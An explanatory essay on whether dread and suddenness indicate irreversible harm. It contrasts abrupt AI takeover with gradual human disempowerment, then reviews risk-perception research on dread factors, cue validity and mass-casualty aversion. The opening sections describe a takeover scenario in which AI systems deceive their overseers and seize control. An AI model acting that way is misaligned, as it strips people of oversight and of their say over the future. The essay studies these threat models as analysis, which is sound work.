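# Do dread and suddenness signal irreversible harm?

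## What would it mean for dread to track irreversibility?

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe two broad ways people could permanently lose their say over the future. In an *abrupt takeover*, AI systems seize decisive control quickly, perhaps after deceiving the people who oversee them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and treats it as the conventional picture of an AI catastrophe.

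In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss could become "effectively irreversible" without any coordinated grab for power by the AI systems.

On paper both scenarios end with people unable to get their influence back. The takeover is much the more frightening to imagine, though, because it seems to come without warning and to leave nothing anyone could do. Does that difference in feeling correspond to a difference in harm? If dread runs higher where a loss is permanent, it deserves some weight as evidence. If it merely runs higher where things happen fast, people who follow it will prepare for the takeover and let disempowerment go by. (Dread here is the ordinary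 feeling. Psychologists also speak of a *dread factor*, a group of correlated hazard ratings, such as "uncontrollable" and "fatal", that best predicts how risky lay people judge a hazard to be.)

### Four properties behind one feeling

Dread combines reactions to how fast a harm arrives, how much warning comes before it, whether people can influence it and whether they can undo it, although these can vary separately in real cases.

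Here, *suddenness* means a short time between the first visible sign of a harm and its full extent. A sudden harm can still come with warning. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after take-off in 1986, killing everyone on board. Engineers had correctly identified the danger that a rubber seal would fail in the cold. NASA's managers could have stopped the launch, but they went ahead under pressure to keep to a schedule. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how an organisation can identify a danger correctly and still make a bad decision.

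Slow harm can come with no useful warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the worry that, in gradual disempowerment, human control would decrease subtly and people might not notice until they had already ceded authority.

Influence and reversibility are also easy to confuse, but people can influence some harms that they cannot undo. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues argued in *Climate tipping points* (2019) that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already be retreating irreversibly, and that with losses from other ice sheets the world may have committed itself to about ten metres of sea-level rise. People may be unable to stop that rise, but they can still greatly change its pace. By the article's estimates, it could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming and less than a thousand above 2°C.

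A loss is *irreversible* if no available action would restore what was lost at an acceptable cost. Much of the writing on AI blurs this condition about cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition but bases its whole framework on the difference between extremely costly and impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the category "bounded" loss of control for events that people could contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.

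Keeping the two apart seems right. Suppose that regaining control meant switching off a country's data centres for a month. That would be dreadful and expensive, but a government might reasonably decide to do it. Whether the loss counts as irreversible then depends on how much people are willing to pay, which can change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a looser test, "no clear path to regaining control", and applies it both to people passively ceding control and to AI systems actively undermining it. A path may exist even if nobody can see it clearly, so this test will include some losses that later turn out to be recoverable.

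### Irreversible damage and irreversible loss of control

Nearly every serious disaster does irreversible damage in the sense that the dead cannot be brought back, even when the survivors recover, rebuild and change the rules to prevent a recurrence. An irreversible loss of control is different because it means nobody can change course any more, whatever the damage so far.

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals have layers, so people can lose control at one layer and keep it at another. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover, slow down and arrive safely, or the same skid may end in a fatal crash. In their account of the Titanic, the ship could have stayed afloat with four ruptured watertight compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five and the crew lost the ship. That loss was irreversible, but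 it did not by itself determine what happened to the passengers. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, they would probably have reached New York, late and cold, but well over half of them died.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints for a civilisation: human extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and permanent disempowerment. A catastrophe might kill an enormous number of people but leave survivors a workable route to recovery, while a large, healthy and prosperous population might permanently lose all meaningful influence over where its civilisation is going. Counting deaths would rank the first future as worse, even though only the second is permanent for the civilisation.

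They put the point into probability notation. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, let E be the event of reaching at least one of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all of them once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance and that people would escape every endpoint in 80% of catastrophes. The first part of the equation is then 2%. If the last term, the chance of sliding into permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, is 3%, the total is 5%, and someone who worries only about catastrophes has left out more than half of it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. Their equation only organizes the probabilities, but it is useful because it shows that ignoring the last term amounts to setting it at zero.

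They also insist that a long-lasting loss need not be permanent. A society's failure to recover within a century doesn't show that it never will, so calling the loss irreversible requires explaining why recovery would remain impossible. This standard is especially relevant to the gradual scenario. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. build their scenarios from feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition and conflict that could slow or reverse the process. If he is right, gradual disempowerment may not be permanent. Dread therefore cannot replace an argument that the harm in either AI scenario would be irreversible.

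### Time to correct

The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available action can prevent or undo the outcome, whether or not anyone notices. The sinking of the Titanic passed this point when the fifth compartment ruptured, but the ship floated for more than two hours afterward. Anyone on deck who judged by what they could see would have placed the point of no return far too late.

The *correction window* is the time from recognising a problem to the point of no return. The *response time* is how long people need to decide on a remedy, carry it out and see it work. Correction can succeed only if the response time fits within the correction window. If people recognise the problem after the point of no return, they have no time left to correct it.

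Lenton and colleagues use a close relative of this comparison to define an emergency:

E = p × D × τ / T

The first two terms are the insurer's measure of risk, probability times damage. (E here stands for emergency, not for an endpoint.) The fraction measures urgency, where τ is the reaction time to an alert and T is the time left in which to intervene. When τ/T exceeds one, they write, "we have lost control". In 2019 they estimated that the time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best. The climate science behind those estimates is contested, and both τ and T are quite uncertain, but the structure of the formula can be applied to other harms. The fraction has no term for how fast the damage unfolds, so it can already be too late to prevent a harm that will take millennia to arrive.

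If a harm comes without warning and passes its point of no return before it is complete, the window can't be longer than the time from its first sign to its full extent, so a sudden harm leaves a short window. A slower harm may also leave a short one, because its point of no return can come soon after the first sign.

All of this affects *expected harm*, the sum of possible losses, each weighted by its probability, after allowing for the chance of correction. Kasirzadeh illustrates the calculation without correction, using a chatbot that gives incorrect medical advice 1% of the time. At an average liability cost of $500,000 per error, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. If a pharmacist caught half of the errors before anyone took a pill, the expected cost would fall to $2,500, but it would remain $5,000 if nobody could correct them.

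Irreversibility therefore raises expected harm, other things being equal, but it is a poor proxy for expected harm. A flood that ruins a region's harvest for two years is far worse than the loss of a family photograph in a fire, even though the flood's damage is reversible in economic terms and the loss of the photograph is permanent. Even a feeling that picked out irreversible losses perfectly would not, by itself, indicate how large they were.

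### When a sign carries information

In psychology, *cue validity* measures how well one thing indicates another. Corter and Gluck (1992) give a standard definition, which is the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has some feature. For example, it could be the probability that an animal is a bird given that it has wings. That probability can mislead when taken alone, so cue validity here means how much more often a property occurs when a sign is present than when it is absent.

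In an invented list of 100 hazards, 40 are sudden and 60 are gradual. Ten of the sudden hazards and 15 of the gradual ones are irreversible, which is a quarter of each group. Knowing that a hazard on this list is sudden therefore doesn't help predict whether anyone can undo it. Someone who looked only at the sudden hazards could mistake their rate for a reason to fear suddenness, because they wouldn't see that the gradual hazards have the same rate.

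If 20 of the 40 sudden hazards were irreversible instead, the rate would be 50% for sudden hazards and 25% for gradual ones, so suddenness would be a real sign of irreversibility. But a person who guarded only against sudden harms would still miss 15 of the 35 irreversible hazards, because those 15 are gradual. If only 4 of the sudden hazards were irreversible, the rates would be 10% for sudden hazards and 25% for gradual ones, and suddenness would be a mild sign that a hazard is reversible.

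Real hazards fill all four combinations.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss within the hour | The asteroid impact 66 million years ago that finished off the dinosaurs, apart from the birds |
| **Gradual** | The thinning of the ozone layer over decades, now slowly healing after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible | The extinction of a species as people clear its habitat over generations |

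One case per cell shows that each combination exists, but not how common it is, and cue validity depends on how common it is. A case's cell also depends on what one counts as lost. Ozone depletion is reversible if the loss is the ozone layer, which can heal, but irreversible if the loss is the people who died of skin cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light. The table sorts cases by the state of the system (prices, the atmosphere, a living species) because that is the kind of loss at stake in the two AI scenarios.

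Dread could track irreversibility without the frightened person working out what can be undone. Many plant poisons taste bitter, and a child who spits out a bitter leaf is responding to a sign of poison without knowing any chemistry. Dread could respond to signs of irreversible harm in the same way, with the person aware only of the feeling. Dread could therefore track irreversibility even if people cannot say what it responds to, or give bad reasons for it afterwards.

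The same example shows how tracking fails, since many useful medicines also taste bitter and the child spits those out too. According to *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between perceptual cues and the states or traits they indicate. Such a correlation can hold in some surroundings and not in others. Suppose the list with 20 irreversible sudden hazards described the dangers of a farming village, and the list with 10 described those of a modern city. A villager who moved to the city would feel the same dread just as strongly and find it just as convincing, but it would no longer indicate what can be undone.

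There is no list of AI cases to count, because nobody has observed a takeover or a completed disempowerment. Experts disagree widely about how likely any severe loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed studies of the relevant properties in AI systems and rated the case for loss of control as weak so far. It attributes that rating to immature evaluation methods, not to a finding that the risk is low. Any argument for trusting dread about AI therefore has to rest on dread's cue validity for other hazards, and on evidence that AI resembles those hazards in the respects that made the cue work.

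## Which features of a hazard make people dread it?

Whether dread signals irreversible harm depends partly on what makes people dread a hazard. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by asking members of the public to rate dozens of hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear reactors, on long questionnaires. They call this approach the *psychometric paradigm*.

### From questionnaires to a map of hazards

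Participants first judge how risky each hazard is overall. *Rating the Risks*, an early report by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, describes how four groups judged 30 activities and technologies. The groups were League of Women Voters members, students, community club members, and experts. Everyone gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

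The same people then rate each hazard on several characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the original nine: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the effect comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it in the everyday sense, and how severe the consequences are.

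Next, the researchers average the answers and look for characteristics that rise and fall together from one hazard to the next. In *Rating the Risks*, for example, people typically thought that voluntary risks were also well known and controllable. When ratings overlap this much, a statistical method called factor analysis can replace them with a few underlying scores. With two factors, the model is

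rating = a × D + b × U + error

D and U are a hazard's scores on the two factors. The numbers a and b are the characteristic's loadings, which show how closely it is related to each factor. If "fatal" had a loading of 0.9 on D and 0.1 on U, a hazard's D score would be a good guide to how fatal people think it is, and its U score would add almost nothing. Once the loadings are calculated, researchers name each factor based on the characteristics that load heavily on it, so a factor with "dread" in its name doesn't necessarily measure fear.

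Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, published the best-known result, a map of 81 hazards based on ratings of 18 characteristics. He called the horizontal axis "dread risk" and the vertical axis "unknown risk". Nuclear power is at the dreaded end of the map and X-rays are at the other, although both involve radiation. Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a course page, reproduces the characteristics that define each axis. In slightly expanded wording, the high ends are:

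| Dread factor | Unknown factor |
|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | Not observable |
| Dreaded | Unknown to the people exposed |
| Globally catastrophic | Delayed in its effect |
| Fatal | New |
| Unfair in who bears the risk | Unknown to science |
| Kills many people at once | |
| High risk to future generations | |
| Not easily reduced | |
| Increasing | |
| Involuntary | |

Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

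### Suddenness is not on the dread list

How soon a hazard takes effect belongs to the unknown factor, where a delay raises the hazard's score. This fits poorly with the popular idea that people dread sudden hazards. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives a typical version of that idea, that people are more afraid of things that can kill many of them "suddenly and violently and all in one place", such as a plane crash, than of heart disease.

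That sentence combines speed with the number of deaths, the violence and the location. The questionnaires separate at least the first two, and dread goes with the number of deaths rather than the speed. Real hazards can also have one without the other. A heart attack can kill one person within minutes, while a reactor accident can cause cancers that kill many people over decades. In *Rating the Risks*, nuclear power, the standard example of a dreaded technology, scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, but participants described its effects as delayed.

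The questionnaire doesn't rule out an effect of suddenness on dread, because none of its 18 characteristics is about warning time. One characteristic is whether *death* is immediate or delayed, but that delay is measured from exposure, while suddenness is measured from the first visible sign. Asbestos can cause a cancer decades after someone breathes it in, but the patient may die within a year or so of the first symptoms. That hazard counts as delayed on the questionnaire, even though the illness is fairly sudden once symptoms appear. The question about catastrophic risks does touch slightly on suddenness, since it contrasts risks that kill people one at a time with risks that kill large numbers "at once".

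In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) used a regression to estimate how well each characteristic predicted a hazard's average dread rating with the others held constant. They reanalysed ratings of 90 hazards that Slovic and two colleagues had collected from 175 people, leaving out six items, such as warfare and terrorism, that a risk manager could do little about. Harm to future generations was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.57, meaning that a hazard one standard deviation higher on that scale tended to score 0.57 standard deviations higher on dread. The coefficient was 0.37 for immediacy and 0.21 for killing many people at once.

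The immediacy result is weak evidence on whether people dread immediate or delayed harms more. Gregory and Mendelsohn take it to mean that people dread immediate harms more, which would support the popular idea, but the direction is doubtful. Their table labels the scale "immediate/delayed", and their other scales appear to run from the first label to the second. For example, newness runs from "new" to "old" and has a negative coefficient, as expected if familiar hazards cause less dread. Read the same way, the immediacy coefficient would mean that people dread *delayed* harms more. When they regrouped the ratings into low, middle and high, the coefficient in their full model also fell from 0.36 to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

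### How close the dread factor comes to irreversibility

"Uncontrollable", "not easily reduced" and "high risk to future generations" are the three items on the dread list that seem to describe irreversible harm, but the first two are mostly about whether people can reduce the risk. As Gregory and Mendelsohn quote it, the control question is how far proper action can reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. Seat belts and speed limits give people plenty of that kind of control over road deaths, which are still irreversible.

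The item about future generations was the best predictor of dread in the regression. It also comes closer to measuring irreversibility, because a harm that reaches people not yet born must last a long time or have lasting effects. But a later generation might be able to repair the damage, and a loss can be permanent for people alive now without affecting anyone born later. None of the 18 questions was about whether anyone could restore what was lost.

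All of these are also beliefs. Factor analysis can show that people who call a hazard dreadful also tend to call it uncontrollable, but not that it is uncontrollable. Measuring the cue validity of dread would require comparing the ratings with what happened when people tried to reverse each kind of harm. The psychometric studies don't make that comparison, though they do compare the ratings with deaths.

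### Dread, deaths and the wish for regulation

Slovic reported that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its current risks reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation to reduce them. In *Rating the Risks*, experts' risk ratings had no relationship to any of the nine characteristics. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards, and the experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that "risk" seemed to mean annual deaths to them. Lay ratings followed annual deaths only moderately. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and the participants' own guesses about deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one.

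The groups disagreed widely about nuclear power. The League members and the students ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 items, the community club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had a chance of about one in two million of happening in any year. That death toll excludes later cancer deaths, so the public may have overestimated the harm by less than the difference suggests.

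For most of the 30 hazards, the experts may have judged the danger accurately while the public reacted to how frightening the hazards seemed. But an expert who equated risk with annual deaths would have rated gradual disempowerment at or near zero, and a catastrophe that has never happened adds nothing to the mortality statistics either.

Gregory and Mendelsohn found that expected deaths predicted how risky people thought a hazard was (coefficient 0.37) but not how much they dreaded it (0.05). They conclude that expected deaths do not explain dread at all, but the relationship seems more likely to be weak than absent, because the coefficient for dread rose to 0.23 and became statistically significant when they regrouped the ratings. They also left the question about control out of the regression because, they argue, risk managers can't do much about people's beliefs about control. Their results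 therefore don't cover control, the characteristic that later studies connect most closely with emotion.

### Severity, control and emotion

Griffiths's doctoral thesis, *Judging dread* (2015), tested whether the dread factor has much to do with feeling. He wrote emotional and neutral versions of the standard dread questions about six hazards and gave different versions to different people. The study had three rounds, with 1,838 respondents from 28 countries in total. If the dread factor measured fear, emotional wording should generally have raised the ratings.

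The wording mainly affected respondents' answers about personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change their estimates of how severe the consequences would be, which had much more influence than control or choice on how serious they judged a risk's consequences to be overall. Griffiths concludes that the dread factor is mainly an unemotional judgement of severity, and that the emotion belongs to a separate factor for control and choice.

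Few people become frightened by reading an adjective, so severity ratings that don't change with emotional wording might still change under real fear. Six hazards is also a small sample. But if Griffiths is right, a high score on the dread factor mostly means "this would be very bad", which is a belief that people can check against evidence. The emotional part responds to having no control over something one didn't choose, and that can happen with harms that are easy to undo. A passenger on a turbulent flight, for example, may be terrified and still land safely.

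*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) also found that perceived control can form a separate factor from perceived severity. The study ran a factor analysis on nine of the standard measures, using survey data on how people in the United States saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread formed one factor for all four subjects, and the two measures of whether the public and scientists understood the risk formed another. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for only two of the subjects.

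Slovic's map compared average ratings across many hazards, whereas this factor analysis compared different people's ratings of one disease. Two characteristics can be correlated across hazards without being correlated across people. For example, nuclear weapons can seem both deadlier and less controllable than bicycles, even if people who think COVID-19 is deadlier don't tend to feel they have less control over it. The result doesn't refute the map, but it is a reason not to treat "the dread factor" as a single thing in people's heads. Someone may find an AI scenario very severe and still think that people could control it, or the reverse.

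### Do people weigh many deaths at once more heavily?

Killing many people at once is on the dread list, and an abrupt takeover is easy to imagine as such a *mass-casualty event*. Some authors call these events "dread risks", a different use of "dread" from the dread factor. If people thought a death was worse when others died at the same moment, that could explain part of the extra dread.

Safety analysts have often assumed something like this. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, describe a family of models in which the social cost of an accident that kills N people is proportional to N raised to a power α:

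cost = N^α

One way to model the harm of an accident that kills N people is N^α. If α is 1, one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 100 accidents with one death each. If α is 1.2, the single accident is about two and a half times as bad as the 100 accidents combined, since 100^1.2 is about 251. The common view was that α is above 1. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no function of N has enough support, partly because an accident also matters as a signal of future trouble.

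Their data also went against the common view. They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10%.

Later studies mostly agree. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviewed them and found more evidence against an aversion to mass-casualty events than for it. The paper defines this aversion as a preference, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Its example is the US president and vice-president flying to a ceremony. Suppose every flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If they fly together, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there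 is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but someone averse to mass-casualty events would put them on separate planes.

Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies of choices about human lives. By their classification, 13 show people preferring the risk of many deaths together, three show an aversion to it, and three are mixed. In one study, researchers asked 222 people about London's Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. In another study, the researcher's estimates for road accidents implied an α of 0.84. At that value, an accident that killed six people would count for about as much as four and a half accidents that each killed one.

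People could give these answers and still worry about catastrophes. One study asked participants to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same weak dose, or give half of the islanders a strong dose and the rest nothing. Ten islanders would die on average under either plan. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, although this made very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely. Their answers about which plan was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so they probably wanted to avoid putting one group at greater risk. Some participants in the road study said afterwards that they would hold planners accountable for many small accidents, but regarded rare large ones as random.

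Wording also makes a large difference. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average death toll. When the options described deaths, 78% took the gamble, in which all 600 might die. When the options described lives saved, 72% took the certain outcome. Because the preference reverses with the description, it is weak evidence of how bad mass deaths are.

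One of the three results that do show the aversion comes from a study of nuclear accidents. Rheinberger and Treich contrast it with the road study and suggest that people object more to mass deaths when the hazard is rare and outside their control than when it is an everyday hazard like driving. Comparing two studies with different methods isn't enough to confirm this, but it fits what Griffiths found about control and emotion. The other two results are weaker, because one came from 22 French officials responsible for local safety and a later replication contradicted the other.

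Nearly all of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, most of them involving fewer than 1,000 lives. Participants were choosing policies, which may have little to do with what frightens them. Someone can fear plane crashes and still prefer to spend a safety budget on preventing a greater number of small accidents. The studies show that people usually don't treat simultaneous deaths as worse when making a considered choice, but they don't settle whether people have a special fear of mass deaths, which some researchers explain in evolutionary terms.

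### What surveys show about AI

Researchers have begun to rate AI on the same scales. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* presents the Basel Risk Norms, which are ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The nine scales include whether people dread the risk or feel calm about it, whether its effects are immediate or delayed, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. But a rating for AI as a whole combines participants' views of chatbots, job losses, weapons and whatever else they think of.

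In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) grouped 5,255 adults from a representative US survey by the Pew Research Center according to their pattern of concerns about AI. The largest group, "concerned pragmatists", made up 42.8% of respondents, and the "extreme alarm" group made up 29.1%. Citing earlier research, they describe AI as a typical example of a hazard that people see as new and hard to control, which would raise its score on both of Slovic's axes. They also found that the more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious its members thought local driving hazards were. Some people may simply worry more than others or see the world as more dangerous, and to that extent their alarm about AI reflects their general outlook more than the features of AI.

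Perceived benefits also affect dread. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which people's overall view of AI depended more on how useful they thought it was than on their fears. In the older ratings, Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people gave lower dread scores to hazards that brought them pleasure or economic benefits. They warn that such ratings may measure harm minus benefit. This could seriously distort ratings of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over each task *because* the AI system does it well. Each step would bring benefits that kept dread low, however much influence people were losing.

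The closest research to a comparison of AI scenarios is a set of three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, participants worried more about present problems such as job losses and discrimination than about future scenarios in which AI threatens humanity. Their concern about present problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings. But comparing present problems with future ones is different from comparing gradual harms with sudden ones. Discrimination by a hiring program is happening now, but governments can ban the program and employers can stop using it, while a threat to humanity could develop gradually.

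No survey seems to have asked people to rate an abrupt takeover and gradual disempowerment on the psychometric scales. Judging by the items on the dread list, the takeover would probably score higher, since people would see it as involuntary, fatal and likely to kill many at once. Disempowerment might match it on risk to future generations, but people would adopt the systems by choice, and perhaps nobody would die. A fair test would end both scenarios with the same permanent loss of influence and ask whether anyone could undo it, a question missing from the older questionnaires. If participants thought the two equally permanent and still dreaded the takeover more, the extra dread would have to come from something other than permanence, such as the deaths or the lack of choice.

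## When is a sudden loss worse than a slow loss of the same size?

People may dread a sudden loss more than a slow one of the same size because the sudden loss is worse. It comes earlier, so the survivors live with it for longer, though this doesn't make it more permanent. It may also push a group below the size it needs to recover, or be complete before anyone can learn from its early stages and change course. Either of these can make a loss permanent when it would otherwise have been temporary.

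### Losing people earlier

In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) argued that it makes sense to fear mass-casualty events more than slow losses of the same size, because a sudden loss leaves the population smaller for longer. Researchers often call this stronger fear a bias, on the grounds that the death toll is the same whether 100 people die in a day or over ten years.

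Their simplest example is a population of 40, with ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. At each step everyone moves up one age group, the elderly die, and each young adult has one child. If nothing goes wrong, the population stays at 40. Now suppose that a disaster kills five young adults at the first step, or that a disease kills one young adult at each of the first five steps. The population then changes as follows:

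| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five die at once | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One dies per step | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

Both populations end up ten people short, not five, because the dead leave no children. After the disaster there are only five young adults, so only five children are born at the next step, and when they grow up there are again only five parents.

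The rows add up to 185 and 205. The disaster therefore costs 20 more person-steps than the disease, where a person-step is one person living through one step. (Bodemer and colleagues call these people-years, but a step in this example is a whole generation.)

But both populations end at 30 and stay there, so the sudden loss came earlier but was no more permanent. When a loss is permanent, how quickly it arrived matters less the further ahead one looks. The gap between the two totals stops growing at the sixth step, while each population remains ten people short at every step. Compared with a population that lost nobody, the one hit by the disaster is 55 person-steps short by then, and the one hit by the disease is 35 short. After 100 steps the shortfalls are 995 and 975, a difference of about 2%.

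Bodemer and colleagues then ran three sets of larger simulations. The first used 160 people, a small group like those in which people lived for most of human history. The sudden risk killed half of one age group at once, and the gradual risk killed the same number of people in that age group over ten years. When the victims were children or young adults, the population lost more people-years to the sudden risk throughout the simulated century. When the victims were older, the difference was smaller, shrank over time, and sometimes reversed.

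A likely reason is that the deaths of people past childbearing age don't reduce later births, and these people would have died before long anyway. Once enough time has passed, both risks should have caused about the same loss, so chance can make either one come out worse. Bodemer and colleagues write in their introduction that the sudden loss was worse in all their simulations, but these cases contradict that claim.

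The second set used the age distribution and growth rate of the US population in 2010, with risks that killed 20% of an age group. This time the sudden risk caused a greater loss whichever age group it hit. The third set ignored age and used a growth model from ecology, with a starting population of 100 people and risks that killed 30% of them. Over a century, the sudden risk caused the loss of 906 more people-years than the gradual one in a growing population, 355 more in a stable one and 137 more in a shrinking one. Without either risk, the stable population would have lived 10,000 people-years, so the extra loss from suddenness was less than 4% of that total.

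Bodemer and colleagues conclude that fearing sudden risks more is "ecologically rational", meaning well suited to people's environment. Their results support the narrower claim that a sudden loss is usually somewhat worse than a gradual loss of the same number of people of the same age. In real decisions the numbers are rarely equal. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* (McNamara, Dall and Houston, 2025) cites an estimate that 1,595 more people died on the roads as a result. Because a sudden loss is only a few per cent worse, its suddenness could not justify exchanging a small risk of sudden loss for a much larger risk of gradual loss.

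Bodemer and colleagues also point out that pandemics, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents tend to kill younger people than diabetes or heart attacks do. The victims' age is a good reason to think those events worse, but it is a separate matter from how suddenly the deaths occur.

McNamara and colleagues agree that people could have evolved to fear some causes of death more than others, but they think Bodemer and colleagues counted the wrong thing. The number of people-years lost depends on how long one keeps counting, and natural selection acts on copies of genes, not on the size of a whole population. Their own model follows everyone who carries a particular gene. Some hazards, such as bad luck in finding food, kill carriers independently of one another. Others, such as storms, kill a proportion p of all the carriers together. Shared deaths slow the gene's long-run growth more than the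 same rate of independent deaths, by a factor of

α = −ln(1 − p) / p

The factor is above one because populations grow by multiplication. If a group of 100 grows by half and then shrinks by half, it goes to 150 and then to 75, even though the two changes average zero. Large swings therefore leave a population smaller than steady changes with the same average would.

When a storm kills 10% of the carriers, each death counts for about 5% more than an independent death, rising to about 50% more when the storm kills 60%. In an attack that kills a few thousand people in a country of 300 million, each death counts for practically the same as an independent death. McNamara and colleagues say that avoiding planes today makes no evolutionary sense unless one is flying with a substantial proportion of one's close relatives.

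In this model, the extra weight comes from many carriers dying of the same cause, not from how quickly they die. A drought that gradually left a group 60% smaller than it would otherwise have been would set back its long-run growth exactly as much as a storm that killed 60% overnight. The extra weight would be smaller if people often moved between groups, because a disaster that struck one group would then kill only a small share of the gene's carriers. Present-day hunter-gatherers do often move between groups, although McNamara and colleagues reply that neighbouring groups may have suffered the same bad weather.

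### Falling below the size needed to recover

The factor in that formula rises without limit as p approaches one, because a group with no survivors can never grow back. Real groups may become unable to recover well before the last death, if they need a certain number of adults to find food, defend themselves and raise children.

Suppose a group of 100 people can regrow by five a year, up to its original size, as long as it has at least 50 members. With fewer than 50, it cannot feed itself and eventually dies out. An epidemic that kills 60 people in one winter leaves 40, too few for the group to survive. A disease that kills six people a year for ten years also kills 60, but the group replaces five of the six each year. It has 90 members after ten years and is back to 100 two years later.

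Here suddenness makes the loss irreversible because people die faster than the group can replace them, but that can also happen in a slow loss. If the disease never went away, the group would shrink by one person a year and fall below 50 after about half a century. If the group could not regrow at all, ten years of the disease would leave it with 40 members, the same number as the epidemic.

Such thresholds might explain some of the fear of mass deaths. For most of human history, people lived in bands of a few dozen, and neighbouring bands formed communities of 100 to 200. Anyone who lost their whole community might have been alone for days or longer, with nobody to help them find food or recover from an injury. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, proposed that people are therefore especially afraid of events that could kill about as many people as a typical social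 circle contains. If so, people would not be more afraid of events that could kill many more.

In four of the nine experiments, participants read that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, then rated their fear from 0 to 10. Among 83 Spanish students, average fear of the disease was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but practically the same for 100 and 1,000. The other experiments had a similar pattern, although some were very small. The factory accident experiment had 30 participants across all three death tolls, and its difference of 1.6 points between 10 and 100 deaths had a standard error of 1.1.

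In two further experiments, participants said how many deaths it would take to cause the greatest fear, and the median answer was 100 both times. In one of them, participants also counted the people in their social circles, and the median was 77. Participants could tell the larger numbers apart when no lives were at stake. People in a German sample said losing 1,000 euros would upset them more than losing 100, but their fear of a disease hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 deaths.

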